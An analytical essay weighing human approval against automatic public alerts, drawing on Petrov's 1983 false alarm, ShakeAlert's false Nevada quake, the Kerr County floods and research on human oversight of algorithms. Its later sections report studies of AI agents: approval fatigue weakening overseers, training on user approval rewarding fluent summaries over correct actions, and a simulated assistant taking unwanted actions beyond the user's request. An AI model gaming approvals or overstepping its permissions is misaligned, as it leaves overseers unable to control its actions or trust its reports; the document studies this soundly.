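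Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. His training had led him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he decided that nobody would start a war with five. The radar operators had registered nothing. That was weak evidence so soon after a launch, because radar could pick up missiles only well into their flight, but Petrov considered radar more reliable than the satellites. The strength of the alarm also bothered him, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. According to Chatham House, he also knew the equipment, having spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

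Petrov put the odds at 50-50, and learned that he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and no missile had landed.

Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight. To prevent false alarms, its designers had given it a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But that angle helped to cause a false alarm near the autumn equinox, when the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up and high clouds over the base could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* recounts a similar error in 1960, when an American radar misidentified the rising moon as a Soviet missile.

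Engineers can write a test for reflected sunlight once they know about it, and the Soviet Union did rewrite the software. It also appears to have dedicated another satellite to watching the same bases from a different angle. The advocates' best point is that Petrov could reject the warning before anyone knew what had gone wrong, because it did not fit his idea of how a nuclear war would begin.

### How much weight the story can bear

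Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. Podvig, who co-wrote the admiring account in 2000, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything based on that information. Several command centres stood between Petrov and the national leadership, and Podvig says the Soviet process required evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a strike. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, likewise said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Both men may be right about the procedure, but they cannot know how frightened leaders would have behaved if the duty officer had told them the attack was real.

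Petrov may not have been in the loop, in the sense used here. Podvig says that launch alerts moved up the chain automatically. If so, the warning had already gone out, and Petrov corrected it before anyone acted on it, which puts him on the loop. Human approval came later in the chain, at the decision to retaliate. The story is still good evidence for human judgement, but it doesn't show that a person has to decide before the alert goes out.

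It also depended heavily on who was on duty. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague. He said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of the others would have reported an attack. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who knew him, thought that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. A warning agency that wants its staff to question the computer as Petrov did therefore has to train them to do so and allow them to act on their doubts. If its rules require the approver to repeat what the computer shows, as Petrov's did, the approver only adds delay.

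Another difficulty is that no American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every missile warning of the Cold War would have been right every time. The case shows a person stopping a false alert, but it cannot show how often the same scepticism would have led someone to dismiss a real one. That rate matters a great deal for floods and tornadoes, where the danger is often real.

Human judgement had failed earlier that month. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Chatham House describes how ground controllers confused it with an American surveillance plane. The fighter pilot reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, which might have made them reconsider, but they ordered him to fire. These people also had context and the power to refuse. Two cases cannot show how often people get such decisions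 right, and neither is a good enough reason to choose an alerting system.

### ShakeAlert's earthquake that never happened

Shortly after eight in the morning on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although there had been no earthquake of any size. Nobody held a position like Petrov's when the alert went out.

The USGS gave its preliminary explanation in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). ShakeAlert had received bad data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border:

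- Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres were malfunctioning.
- At a fourth station, the seismometer itself malfunctioned.
- The fifth station was in a city and picked up local noise. Urban stations often do this, though the noise is rarely strong enough to matter.

The software classified the five signals as a single earthquake. It has safeguards against signals of this kind, but the USGS called them "insufficient in this case" without specifying which check had failed. Agreement among several stations is normally good evidence of an earthquake because five instruments seldom break at once, but it is much weaker evidence when three of the five share a communications fault.

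Graff (2025) had earlier reported part of the cause in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, said the station had created problems with data transmission and that the system should have discarded the data but had not.

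The alert reached people through the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and the alert functions built into phones. Residents of Lyon County, around the supposed epicentre, received it, according to 2 News Nevada (2025). So did people in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 290 kilometres away, whose phones displayed instructions to drop, cover and hold on. At least one television station reported the earthquake. Police near the supposed epicentre had felt nothing, according to *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

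The USGS posted a cancellation on X and deleted the earthquake from its websites and data feeds, but phones had already sounded the alert. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED it was the first "through and through" false alert. In earlier mistakes, the system had alerted too many people about real earthquakes. According to MyShake, there had been more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

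De Groot also said "Nobody dropped the ball", according to The Washington Times (2025), which reported the designers' view that human error was not involved because the alerts are automated. An advocate of human approval could argue that this remark describes the problem. People across two states received phone alerts telling them to take cover, and no one had decided to send them. The people who designed the safeguards and maintained the stations had made their choices long before that morning, and none of them had judged this particular alert.

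Six days later, five Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to the USGS director (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking that did not occur, and how the agency was working with state and local officials to assess the effects. They also asked what criteria determine whether an alert goes out, what safeguards check anomalous readings before a public alert, and whether the agency was considering "additional verification measures". Human review would be one such measure, but the letter does not propose it.

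Graff reported that ShakeAlert had temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations during the investigation. In January 2026 the USGS said it was still working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping detection and delivery extremely fast. It did not mention adding a person to the decision.

ShakeAlert has kept running without a person approving each alert. On 24 June 2026, it detected a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and the alert reached people in northern Nevada more than 180 miles away, according to KUNR's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026). The USGS is also paying for a $300,000 study of how to bring Nevada fully into ShakeAlert, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program*. The study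 will identify where the state needs more stations. More stations should make it easier to notice when a few faulty ones disagree with their neighbours, which may help catch some of the errors a human reviewer would look for.

### What a reviewer would have cost

A seismologist might well have caught the error. The USGS withdrew the alert before it understood the cause, so its staff evidently didn't need to know the cause to tell that there had been no earthquake. In the Reuters report, Yaareb Altaweel of the National Earthquake Information Center says that duty seismologists already correct automatic reports that exaggerate an earthquake's magnitude or depth. But they do this after release, and nobody has shown that they could do it reliably in a few seconds. People who approve a machine's output also often fail to check it, which would make them less likely to catch an error.

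Even a perfect reviewer needs time, and ShakeAlert's figures show that there was little. The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) estimated how long after the message's release damaging waves would have reached nearby cities if the earthquake had been real. The last two columns of the table show the time that would have remained after a review of five or ten seconds.

| City | Expected shaking | Warning without review | With a 5-second review | With a 10-second review |
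|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson City | Moderate (5) | About 7 seconds | About 2 seconds | None: the waves arrive 3 seconds before the message leaves |
| Reno | Light (4) | About 12 seconds | About 7 seconds | About 2 seconds |
| South Lake Tahoe | Light (4) | About 15 seconds | About 10 seconds | About 5 seconds |

Delivery to phones would further shorten each of these warning times, and people need 5 to 15 seconds to take cover. If a reviewer had spent ten seconds checking the data, almost nobody in these cities would have had a usable warning, and Carson City, where the software predicted the strongest shaking, would have lost the most. The reviewer would also have delayed each of the 170 or so real alerts to stop one false alert.

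California instead plans to shorten the delay before its earthquake alerts arrive. Cal OES reports that in a 2024 earthquake at Highland Park, Los Angeles, the first messages arrived less than six seconds after the earthquake began. Adding ten seconds of human review would nearly triple that delay.

Advocates can partly answer that distant cities have more time for a review. In ShakeAlert's estimates, the waves take a little over a quarter of a second to travel each extra kilometre, so they would have needed about 50 seconds to reach Sacramento and about 80 to reach San Francisco. The system could, in principle, have alerted Carson City at once and held the Bay Area's alert for a seismologist who was already at the screen. That would have spared many of the people who complained of confusion. However, the software predicted only weak shaking even in Sacramento, so a higher threshold for distant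 phones would also have spared them, without a reviewer. Holding distant alerts for review would make more sense in a very large earthquake, which can shake distant cities hard.

### Where the objection from speed stops

Lack of time is a strong argument against requiring human approval for earthquake warnings near the source and for the automatic actions that depend on them, such as slowing trains, but a much weaker one for most other hazards. Petrov had time to think, as Chatham House cites an estimate of 8 to 15 minutes for checking a warning. Japan's tsunami staff already check the software's figures before they issue a warning. River floods, ordinary weather warnings and many volcanic warnings usually leave time for a person to look at a second instrument or call someone at the site.

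Tornadoes and flash floods fall in between. A forecaster may have only minutes, and a one-minute check could use up much of the warning time for the people nearest the danger. But a forecaster can interpret a confusing radar picture, so the check may prevent a false alert or improve the boundary of a real one. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how often it changes the result.

For slower hazards, the important delay is the wait for someone to start the review. In the flood example, as long as the forecaster is awake, they could carefully check the second gauge, ring the bridge keeper and rewrite the message in twenty minutes, and the town would still have more than two hours of warning.

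## The case for automatic alerts under human supervision

Careful review of an alert requires a reviewer who is awake. When the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, in the early hours of 4 July 2025, the county's emergency officials were asleep or out of town. The flood killed 119 people in the county, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

People who favour automatic alerts think any system that waits for approval will eventually have a night like that. Floods come at three in the morning and on holiday weekends, and an emergency office with one employee can hardly cover those hours. An official who is awake may still want one more reading, call a superior who doesn't answer, or hesitate because of complaints about the last false alarm. Each delay is sensible, but together they can use up all the warning time.

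A sensor rule avoids all of them. If the rule is to sound the siren when the river passes three metres at the upper gauge, the siren will sound regardless of the hour or who is on leave. A week after the flood, The Texas Tribune wrote that the appeal of sirens triggered by water height is that nobody has to be awake or make a judgment call.

Advocates of automatic alerts want people to use their judgement mainly before an emergency, when they have time to test the rules. A hydrologist can run the record of an old flood through a proposed rule, see when the siren would have sounded, and lower the threshold if that is too late. An emergency coordinator's judgement can't be tested this way. A correction to the rule also applies to every later flood, whereas what one duty officer learns may be lost when that officer leaves. ShakeAlert's staff already work this way, and after the false Nevada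 alert they began changing how the software handles false triggers. During a flood, the supervisor's job is to silence false alarms and to sound the siren when the rule has failed to.

### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

Between 7 and 12 inches of rain (18 to 30 centimetres) fell near the headwaters of the river's south fork, most of it within three hours. At Hunt, where the two forks meet, the river rose 29 feet (nearly nine metres) in three hours, according to The Texas Tribune's (2026) comparison of the 2025 flood with the next one.

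National Weather Service forecasters sent alerts to phones around the two forks at 1:14, 3:35 and 4:03 a.m., and sent more after that. But some people had no signal or had turned alerts off, and others had seen too many flood warnings to worry about another. Tom Fahy, a Weather Service union official, told the Washington Examiner in *Kerr County lacked ‘last mile’ warning to get NWS alerts to residents* that "there was nobody listening at 4 o'clock in the morning".

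The county ran its own alert service, CodeRED, which sends messages to residents who sign up. In 2021 it had linked CodeRED to FEMA's alerting system so that messages could also reach tourists, according to Good Morning America. Nobody in the county sent a flash flood alert through FEMA's system that night. A CodeRED message went out at 5:01. At a legislative hearing four weeks later, officials confirmed a 40-minute lag in sending mass warnings (Texas Public Radio, *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4*, 2025).

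Several of the human failings on the advocates' list contributed to the delay:

- **Absence.** Rob Kelly, the county judge (in Texas, the county's top elected executive), was out of town at a lake. William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator, was off sick, and the county had appointed no backup. Both told legislators that they woke at about 5:30, according to a timeline by KSAT (2025), half an hour after the CodeRED message.
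- **Waiting for permission.** Dispatchers held back alerts because they were waiting for a supervisor's approval, according to Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*.
- **Overload.** The hearing also heard that phone calls and radio traffic had overwhelmed the dispatchers. Two operators took more than 400 emergency calls.
- **Fear of a false alarm.** Local officials later said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations, according to Keller and Boone (2026), in *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems*, an Associated Press report.

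A year later, Sheriff Larry Leitha explained why the department would not release unconfirmed reports of deaths: "If I put it out there, I own it." Waiting for confirmation is a good rule for announcing casualties but a dangerous one for flood warnings, because confirmation may not come until the water arrives.

Kerr County already had an emergency plan, though a better written one might have helped. The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025) describes the plan as generic and five years old, and reports that officials did not follow it in some cases. Advocates of automation can fairly point out that a plan that relies on people works only if someone is there to carry it out.

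San Marcos, Texas, has 14 sirens that sound automatically when the Weather Service issues a flash flood warning for the city. If Kerr County had owned sirens that followed the same rule, they would presumably have sounded at about 1:14, nearly four hours before the county's CodeRED message. If the trigger had instead been a flash flood emergency, the Weather Service's most serious category, they would have sounded after that message. KSAT's timeline puts the emergency for the river from Hunt down to Center Point at 5:36.

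### Senate Bill 3 and the six sirens

Texas legislators responded with Senate Bill 3, which took effect in September 2025. It covers 30 counties named in the governor's disaster declaration. Within them, the Texas Water Development Board (TWDB) identifies areas prone to flash floods, and the city or county responsible for each area must install, maintain and operate sirens there. The state set aside $50 million for sirens, gauges and related equipment. A county or city that does not comply cannot get other financial help from the board.

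The law requires sirens but does not specify who or what should activate them. TWDB's *Flash Flood Warning Siren Guide* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, calls automation "a local decision". Each community must name at least one river gauge as a trigger and set its threshold, and authorised staff must be able to start the siren by hand. According to the guide, an automatic trigger reduces delays and lapses, especially at night and on holidays, but may cause more false alarms if nobody reviews the data first.

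Kerr County at first seemed headed for automation. In December 2025, according to Insurance Journal, Tom Moser, a former county commissioner who led the project team, presented a plan for a system that would combine Weather Service forecasts with data from more than 100 rain and river gauges. When the river reached a certain level, the system would publish alerts on a website, trigger the sirens and switch on flashing road signs. Moser put the cost at about $5 million and wanted people to have at least 15 minutes to get away. Kerrville's mayor, Joe Herring, said residents had asked for a "data-driven, automated warning system", according to FOX 4's *Kerr County installs first flash flood warning sirens under Senate Bill 3* (2026).

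By May 2026 the county had six working sirens, all in its western part near the youth camps, each with a range of about a mile. The Upper Guadalupe River Authority (UGRA), the public agency that manages the river in the county, paid for them. Shorey Harmon, who became emergency management coordinator in May, told a public meeting in June that he would decide whether to sound them based on Weather Service reports and gauge readings. He was the only employee listed on his office's website.

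The equipment would allow either arrangement. UGRA's *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* lists Weather Service emergencies, river levels, rainfall and manual activation as possible triggers. It also explains that data from RiverHub, the authority's new online dashboard, will go to the siren system so that emergency managers can "make the right decision at the right time". Managers can sound the sirens from the sheriff's office, the courthouse, a website or their phones, but someone still has to be awake and willing to decide.

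Stuart Gross, the code enforcement officer in Ingram, a small city in the county, praised Harmon for answering the phone but still wanted an automated system. If somebody "has to push the button", Gross told Satija and Grunau, "I don't think it's any good." Gross objected to relying on a person to send the alert, and a more reliable coordinator wouldn't fully address that objection, because the coordinator could still be asleep when a warning was needed.

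Other sirens in the region go off automatically when water rises. River Sentry, a company founded after the 2025 flood, sells these siren towers to campsites, caravan parks and hotels.

| Sirens | What sets them off | Does a person approve the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Kerr County | The emergency coordinator, using forecasts and gauges | Yes, a county official |
| Comal County | Emergency staff, using water level and rate of rise; the county is working on an automatic trigger | Yes, county staff |
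| San Marcos | A Weather Service flash flood warning | Yes, but a forecaster and not the city |
| Guadalupe County | A Weather Service flood or tornado warning | Yes, but a forecaster and not the county |
| River Sentry's private towers | Water reaching the sensor | No |

San Marcos and Guadalupe County have only partly automated their warnings. Like Japanese cities on the J-Alert network, they relay warnings automatically, but a forecaster still decides whether to issue one. That forecaster works in an office whose main job is watching the weather, which largely solves the problem of nobody being there to decide. San Marcos officials told the state that they chose automatic activation because they believed a faster response would save more lives. Of the systems in the table, only River Sentry's towers decide to warn without any human involvement.

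### What happened in July 2026

The Guadalupe flooded again on 16 July 2026. According to Commissioner Tom Jones in The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026), Kerr County began sending phone alerts at 1:36 that morning and had sent 59 through CodeRED and FEMA's system before it sounded three of its six sirens, two on the South Fork and one in Hunt. Keller and Boone counted only the wireless alerts that reach every phone in an area, and found four from the county and one from the city of Kerrville. The county left the other three sirens silent because their sites had only minor flooding, UGRA general manager Tara Bushnoe said in Salinas (2026), *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County*.

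A person probably decided to sound the county's sirens, since Harmon had said three weeks earlier that a person would make that decision. Jones said only that the county acted on rising water levels, and Bushnoe said only that it acted under its "protocol". Neither named the person who gave the order or said when the sirens sounded.

Six of River Sentry's towers near Ingram sounded without an order after detecting high water. The company says they woke people at a campground and in nearby homes, who left immediately. County dispatchers heard about it afterwards, according to Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026). This is the company's own account of its product, but it describes what advocates of automation want, which is for the people nearest the water to get the alarm before any official has to make a decision.

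Governor Greg Abbott said that one siren on the river sounded several minutes late (KTTZ, 2026). A slow decision or a slow radio link could have caused the delay, and these would need different fixes.

Only one person died in Kerr County this time, and Jones said the warning system had "worked the way it was designed to work". Too much else had changed between the two floods to tell how much the sirens helped. The rain came in several rounds over days, and forecasters had been briefing local officials since the Sunday before. The county had already set up a command post, and Kelly was awake by about 1:30. Camps upstream, where the county's sirens stood, had little flooding, and the worst damage was from around Ingram downstream. At Center Point, well outside the range of the six sirens, the river rose 32 feet in four hours, according to the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning*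 (2026) for that stretch.

A human decision can work when officials have had days of notice and are already at their posts, as in July 2026. But that example provides little evidence about how well it would work in a flood that arrives without notice on a holiday night, the case that worries advocates of automation.

*What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) describes how Paul Welch, who lives by the river near Comfort, nearly repeated the experience of 2025. Welch stayed up checking RiverHub, a new dashboard, saw nothing alarming at midnight and went to bed. Four hours later a neighbour rang to say that the water upstream had risen 25 feet, which Welch had not seen on the dashboard because he was asleep.

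The county's current procedure is unclear. Before the flood, Kerr County said it was finalising the rules on who may trigger a siren, under what conditions and through what chain of communication. In late June, Harmon called the protocols a "work in progress". When residents asked Bushnoe who makes these decisions, the answer was "Right now it's UGRA and Kerr County", according to Courier Texas' *Kerr County’s new siren-based system seeks to close flood warning gaps*. Bushnoe's later mention of a protocol suggests the county had at least a working version by mid-July. UGRA's *Project Updates* page still lists a plan for "when, why, and how" to activate the sirens as a next step, but the same passage also lists installing the sirens in May, so it may be out of date.

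Other counties are further behind. In late September 2026, Travis County's commissioners were still working on plans to install sirens (King, 2026, *Travis County still working on plans to install flood warning sirens*).

### Collision warnings and automatic brakes

Two floods are too few to show the average harm from relying on a human decision. Cars provide better data because millions of them warn the driver of a likely collision, and many of those also brake by themselves if the driver does not.

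In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50 per cent less often. In 2022 a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety agency studied a larger and newer set of cars and found a wider gap, with reductions of 16 per cent for the warning alone and 49 per cent with braking. Its 2025 update found that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 52 per cent in models from 2021 to 2023, up from 46 per cent in those from 2015 to 2017.

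A driver who gets only a warning is in much the same position as a county coordinator who receives a Weather Service alert. In both cases, a machine has detected the danger, but nothing more happens until the person acts. With automatic braking, the car acts by default and the driver can usually override it. Adding automatic braking to the warning roughly doubled the benefit in the first study and tripled it in the second, even though the driver was already at the controls.

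The comparison has limits. A driver has a second or two, while Kerr County's officials had hours, so an official should do better than a driver if awake but will do worse if asleep. The brakes also stop the car, whereas a siren only warns people, who still have to get out of bed and walk uphill. In Comfort in 2026, firefighters sounded the sirens once and then again about an hour later because some people were lingering.

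### Too few gauges, and too little for a supervisor to go on

A siren triggered by river level can respond only to water that reaches a gauge. In July 2026, Kerr County had nine gauges on the Guadalupe, with one on each of the two forks, which together run for more than 40 miles. In 2025, an older warning system had fallen into disrepair, leaving no working gauge near Camp Mystic, the girls' summer camp where 28 people died. Even a fully automatic siren at the camp would not have sounded if it relied on a nearby gauge.

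Bushnoe hopes to triple the number of gauges if there is money for it. Jones wanted the county to apply for siren money first, in case other counties used it up. The county has agreed to add 26 more sirens. Moser would not have built the system in this order, but told Satija and Grunau that the legislature wanted it that way. Mark Rose, who led the development of a larger flood warning system on the Colorado River in Texas, warned that "your legacy of sirens is going to bite you" without the rest of the work.

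People can partly make up for missing gauges. In Boulder County, Colorado, emergency staff sound the sirens by hand after reports from first responders, and they check radar, gauges and river forecasts before issuing a flood warning. The county trains these staff, whom it calls "para-meteorologists", to read the data. A firefighter who sees water crossing a road can report flooding there as well as a gauge could. This is an advantage of human decisions, but it depends on having trained staff on duty, which Kerr County did not have in 2025.

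An automatic system could instead use Weather Service warnings, as San Marcos does, since forecasters can see heavy rain on radar before it reaches a river gauge. But those warnings cover wide areas and come often. The Weather Service sent 24 flood warnings across parts of southwest Texas in a little over two days in July 2026. Raymond Howard, a city councilmember in Ingram, told the Tribune that he ignored the first alert on the night of the 2025 flood because "we get them, you know, periodically". If a siren sounded for every warning, people might soon ignore it too.

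Automatic equipment also fails without alerting anyone. San Marcos did not maintain its sirens, so they stopped working, and they were not fully back in service until August 2024. The state now requires a silent test every day and an audible one every month, and the case for automation depends on this kind of routine supervision.

Supervising a siren during a flood is harder. Moser's target was 15 minutes of warning, and a ten-minute veto window would use up two thirds of it. At the average rate of the 2025 flood, the river at Hunt would rise by more than a foot and a half in that time. If the supervisor is asleep, the window delays the warning without adding a human check. The risk that the supervisor is unavailable is therefore a reason to avoid a veto window as well as a reason not to require approval.

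Sounding the siren at once and correcting any mistake afterwards would make more sense. The state's guide requires the tone to last at least three minutes and to repeat, and recommends repeating it every 10 to 15 minutes. A supervisor who spots a mistake could cancel the repeats and, where the sirens can broadcast speech, tell people to go home, though some would already have climbed a hill in the rain unnecessarily.

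Human supervision requires a supervisor who can tell when an alert is wrong. If a river fork has only one gauge, an official who doubts its reading can't check it against another on that fork. Even with more gauges, people who only watch automation may lose track of what is happening. The guide recommends requiring two triggers before a siren sounds, unless lives are clearly at risk or someone has seen the flood. But a second trigger also needs another source of data.

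The guide's sample policy on false alarms shows how officials might supervise the rule over a longer period. After one false alarm, staff review the cause and tell the public. A second within 12 months leads to retraining and a technical audit. After a third, the county suspends automatic activation, and staff must verify each alert twice by hand. This gives officials a strong reason to fix bad gauges and thresholds. But unless a county at the third step also put someone on duty at night, it would again be waiting for approval, as Kerr County's dispatchers were in 2025.

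## The case that neither arrangement secures control

A county may go back to checking every alert by hand after three false alarms, but some critics doubt that its staff will catch the fourth. They are just as doubtful about staff who supervise an automatic system, because they think a person's formal role is a poor guide to whether that person can change the outcome.

Suppose the flood office has only one gauge, and a branch lodged against it makes the software forecast a flood that isn't coming. The forecaster has nothing to compare the forecast with, so they approve the alert if the office requires approval (human-in-the-loop) and let it go out if the office uses a ten-minute veto window (human-on-the-loop). The town gets the same false alert under either arrangement.

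### What loop language hides

Wilson and colleagues call the misuse of such labels "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company advertises a product's environmental benefits but doesn't mention the harm it does. An agency announces that it has a human in the loop, and the public assumes somebody competent is checking. The label doesn't show what that person sees, how long they have, or how often they overrule the machine.

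Wilson and colleagues think the label misleads because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of loop. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. Someone steering an undersea vehicle from a ship is in a control loop because they turn the vehicle, watch it respond and correct the turn. In an information loop, people only receive updates. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" about a project doesn't usually expect to do anything.

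They argue that deployed decision systems generally lack the feedback that makes a control loop. Flood warning fits that description because sending an alert doesn't change the river, so a forecaster can't use the gauge to see the alert's effect and adjust. A county could truthfully say that it keeps an official in the loop if it sends the official a copy of each automatic alert, but an official who can't stop or correct the alerts only receives information and controls nothing.

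### The argument, step by step

The critics differ in emphasis, but their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. To change a wrong alert, a person needs information that shows it is wrong, time to act, the skill to judge, and the authority to overrule the machine.
2. Automation tends to take away the information, the time and the skill, even when the authority remains.
3. A person who lacks any of the four cannot reliably change the outcome, whether the system waits for approval or sends by default.
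4. Officials and the public nevertheless treat the presence of a person as a safeguard, and accept systems that they would otherwise question.

If all four steps hold, naming an overseer can reassure people without making them safer.

Few people dispute the first step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list of what a reviewer needs and describes approval without these things as "largely formal". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a stricter list that adds self-control and the right intentions. A forecaster who has stopped caring about the job can still approve every warning without scrutiny, even with four gauges and an hour to spare.

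The second step is much easier to dispute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defends it with the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little direction. An agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so its user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. The agent also asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem the paper calls approval fatigue.

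The argument about skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator is left with the rare, difficult cases where practice matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can make the AI system worse. Developers often train and evaluate these systems on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward smooth summaries over correct actions. A flood office would run the same risk if its supplier tuned the software on forecasters' approvals instead of on what the river did.

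These effects would not affect every warning office equally. A county that sends five alerts a year is unlikely to develop approval fatigue, but its coordinator may go years without judging a serious flood. Mitchell and colleagues collect findings from other fields, including studies of programmers and essay writers, and they call some of the evidence early. The second step is a reasonable expectation for warning staff, but their paper doesn't test it.

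Better software doesn't remove the difficulty. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, adds that proper checking uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. A county that automates its sirens because it can't afford a night shift also can't afford to have people check the system overnight.

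### How an overseer reassures people

Green's main contribution is to the fourth step. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask of people:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Any nominal human involvement, including a click, can satisfy the letter of these rules.
- Fourteen stress human discretion, so that staff may overrule the algorithm. Green cites experiments and court records in which people often overruled it in the wrong cases.
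- Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines it.

Green concludes that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and leave front-line operators to take the blame.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the reasoning that Green objects to. It let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The court worried that the software might be inaccurate and biased, but letting judges keep their discretion did not fix either problem.

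Warning agencies could make the same mistake if they respond to complaints about a jamming gauge by promising that a person will check each alert, instead of fixing the gauge.

Green's evidence for this step is mostly what courts, agencies and suppliers wrote. It shows that officials use human oversight to justify algorithms, but it doesn't measure how much the public believes the officials.

### Proof before reliance

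Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the case. Until an agency produced such evidence, everyone would assume the oversight did not work. Green does not want to remove people and let the algorithms run alone.

The experiments would start with lay people in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and move on to the practitioners who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep recording how staff used the algorithm and when they overruled it.

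Green also proposes matching the person's role to the decision. The table below lists Green's four combinations, with examples from public warning added here.

| | Fixed rules suit the decision | The decision needs discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so. Example: telling everyone to take cover from an earthquake | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps. Example: choosing which streets to evacuate, given a good flood forecast |
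| **The algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps. Example: sounding a siren at a set river level when the only gauge often jams | People decide alone. Example: warning of an eruption at a volcano that seldom erupts |

In the top left cell, Green allows some human supervision but warns that too much could make the decisions worse. Requiring a person to approve earthquake alerts would have that effect.

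Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to test their overseers, for instance by planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the overseer catches. They combine this with rotation, regular practice without the machine, and audits of past decisions. They chose several of these measures because the measures don't depend on overseers noticing their own tiredness.

### Rules beforehand, audits afterwards

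In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a different arrangement for AI agents, with most of the human control before and after the agent acts. The person responsible would write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent would then act within those limits. Afterwards the person would read the record of what it did and revise the rules.

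Their example is a software secretary that turns down meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. Someone approving the refusals one at a time could easily miss this pattern. Similarly, a flood office might find that every alert last winter was defensible, but that the alert boundaries repeatedly left out the same caravan park.

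Baum and colleagues present this as an addition to live oversight, since the rules include when to call a person in. They also concede that it could produce tidy documents and regular inspections that change nothing. They would postpone using a system if nobody could write usable rules for it or check its record against those rules.

Floods suit this approach in one way, because a siren that sounds at three metres is far simpler than an agent that runs someone's correspondence. But serious floods are rare, which makes the siren hard to audit. An agent may give its owner dozens of actions to inspect every hour, while a river may flood seriously once in ten years. An audit after that flood would have one case to learn from and would come too late for the people caught in it.

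Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared rules set in advance with live approval. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

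| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average requests for permission | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

The rules did worst, mainly because participants avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two thirds of the unwanted actions referred to them. The "never" rules stopped everything they covered. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so their reports were a poor guide to how much control they had.

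Kerr County's dispatchers were in effect following an "ask" rule in 2025. Yan's experiment is still a weak test of what Baum and colleagues propose, because the participants were lay people who wrote four broad rules in a session of about 11 minutes and could not inspect the results and revise the rules.

### Untested oversight, or all oversight?

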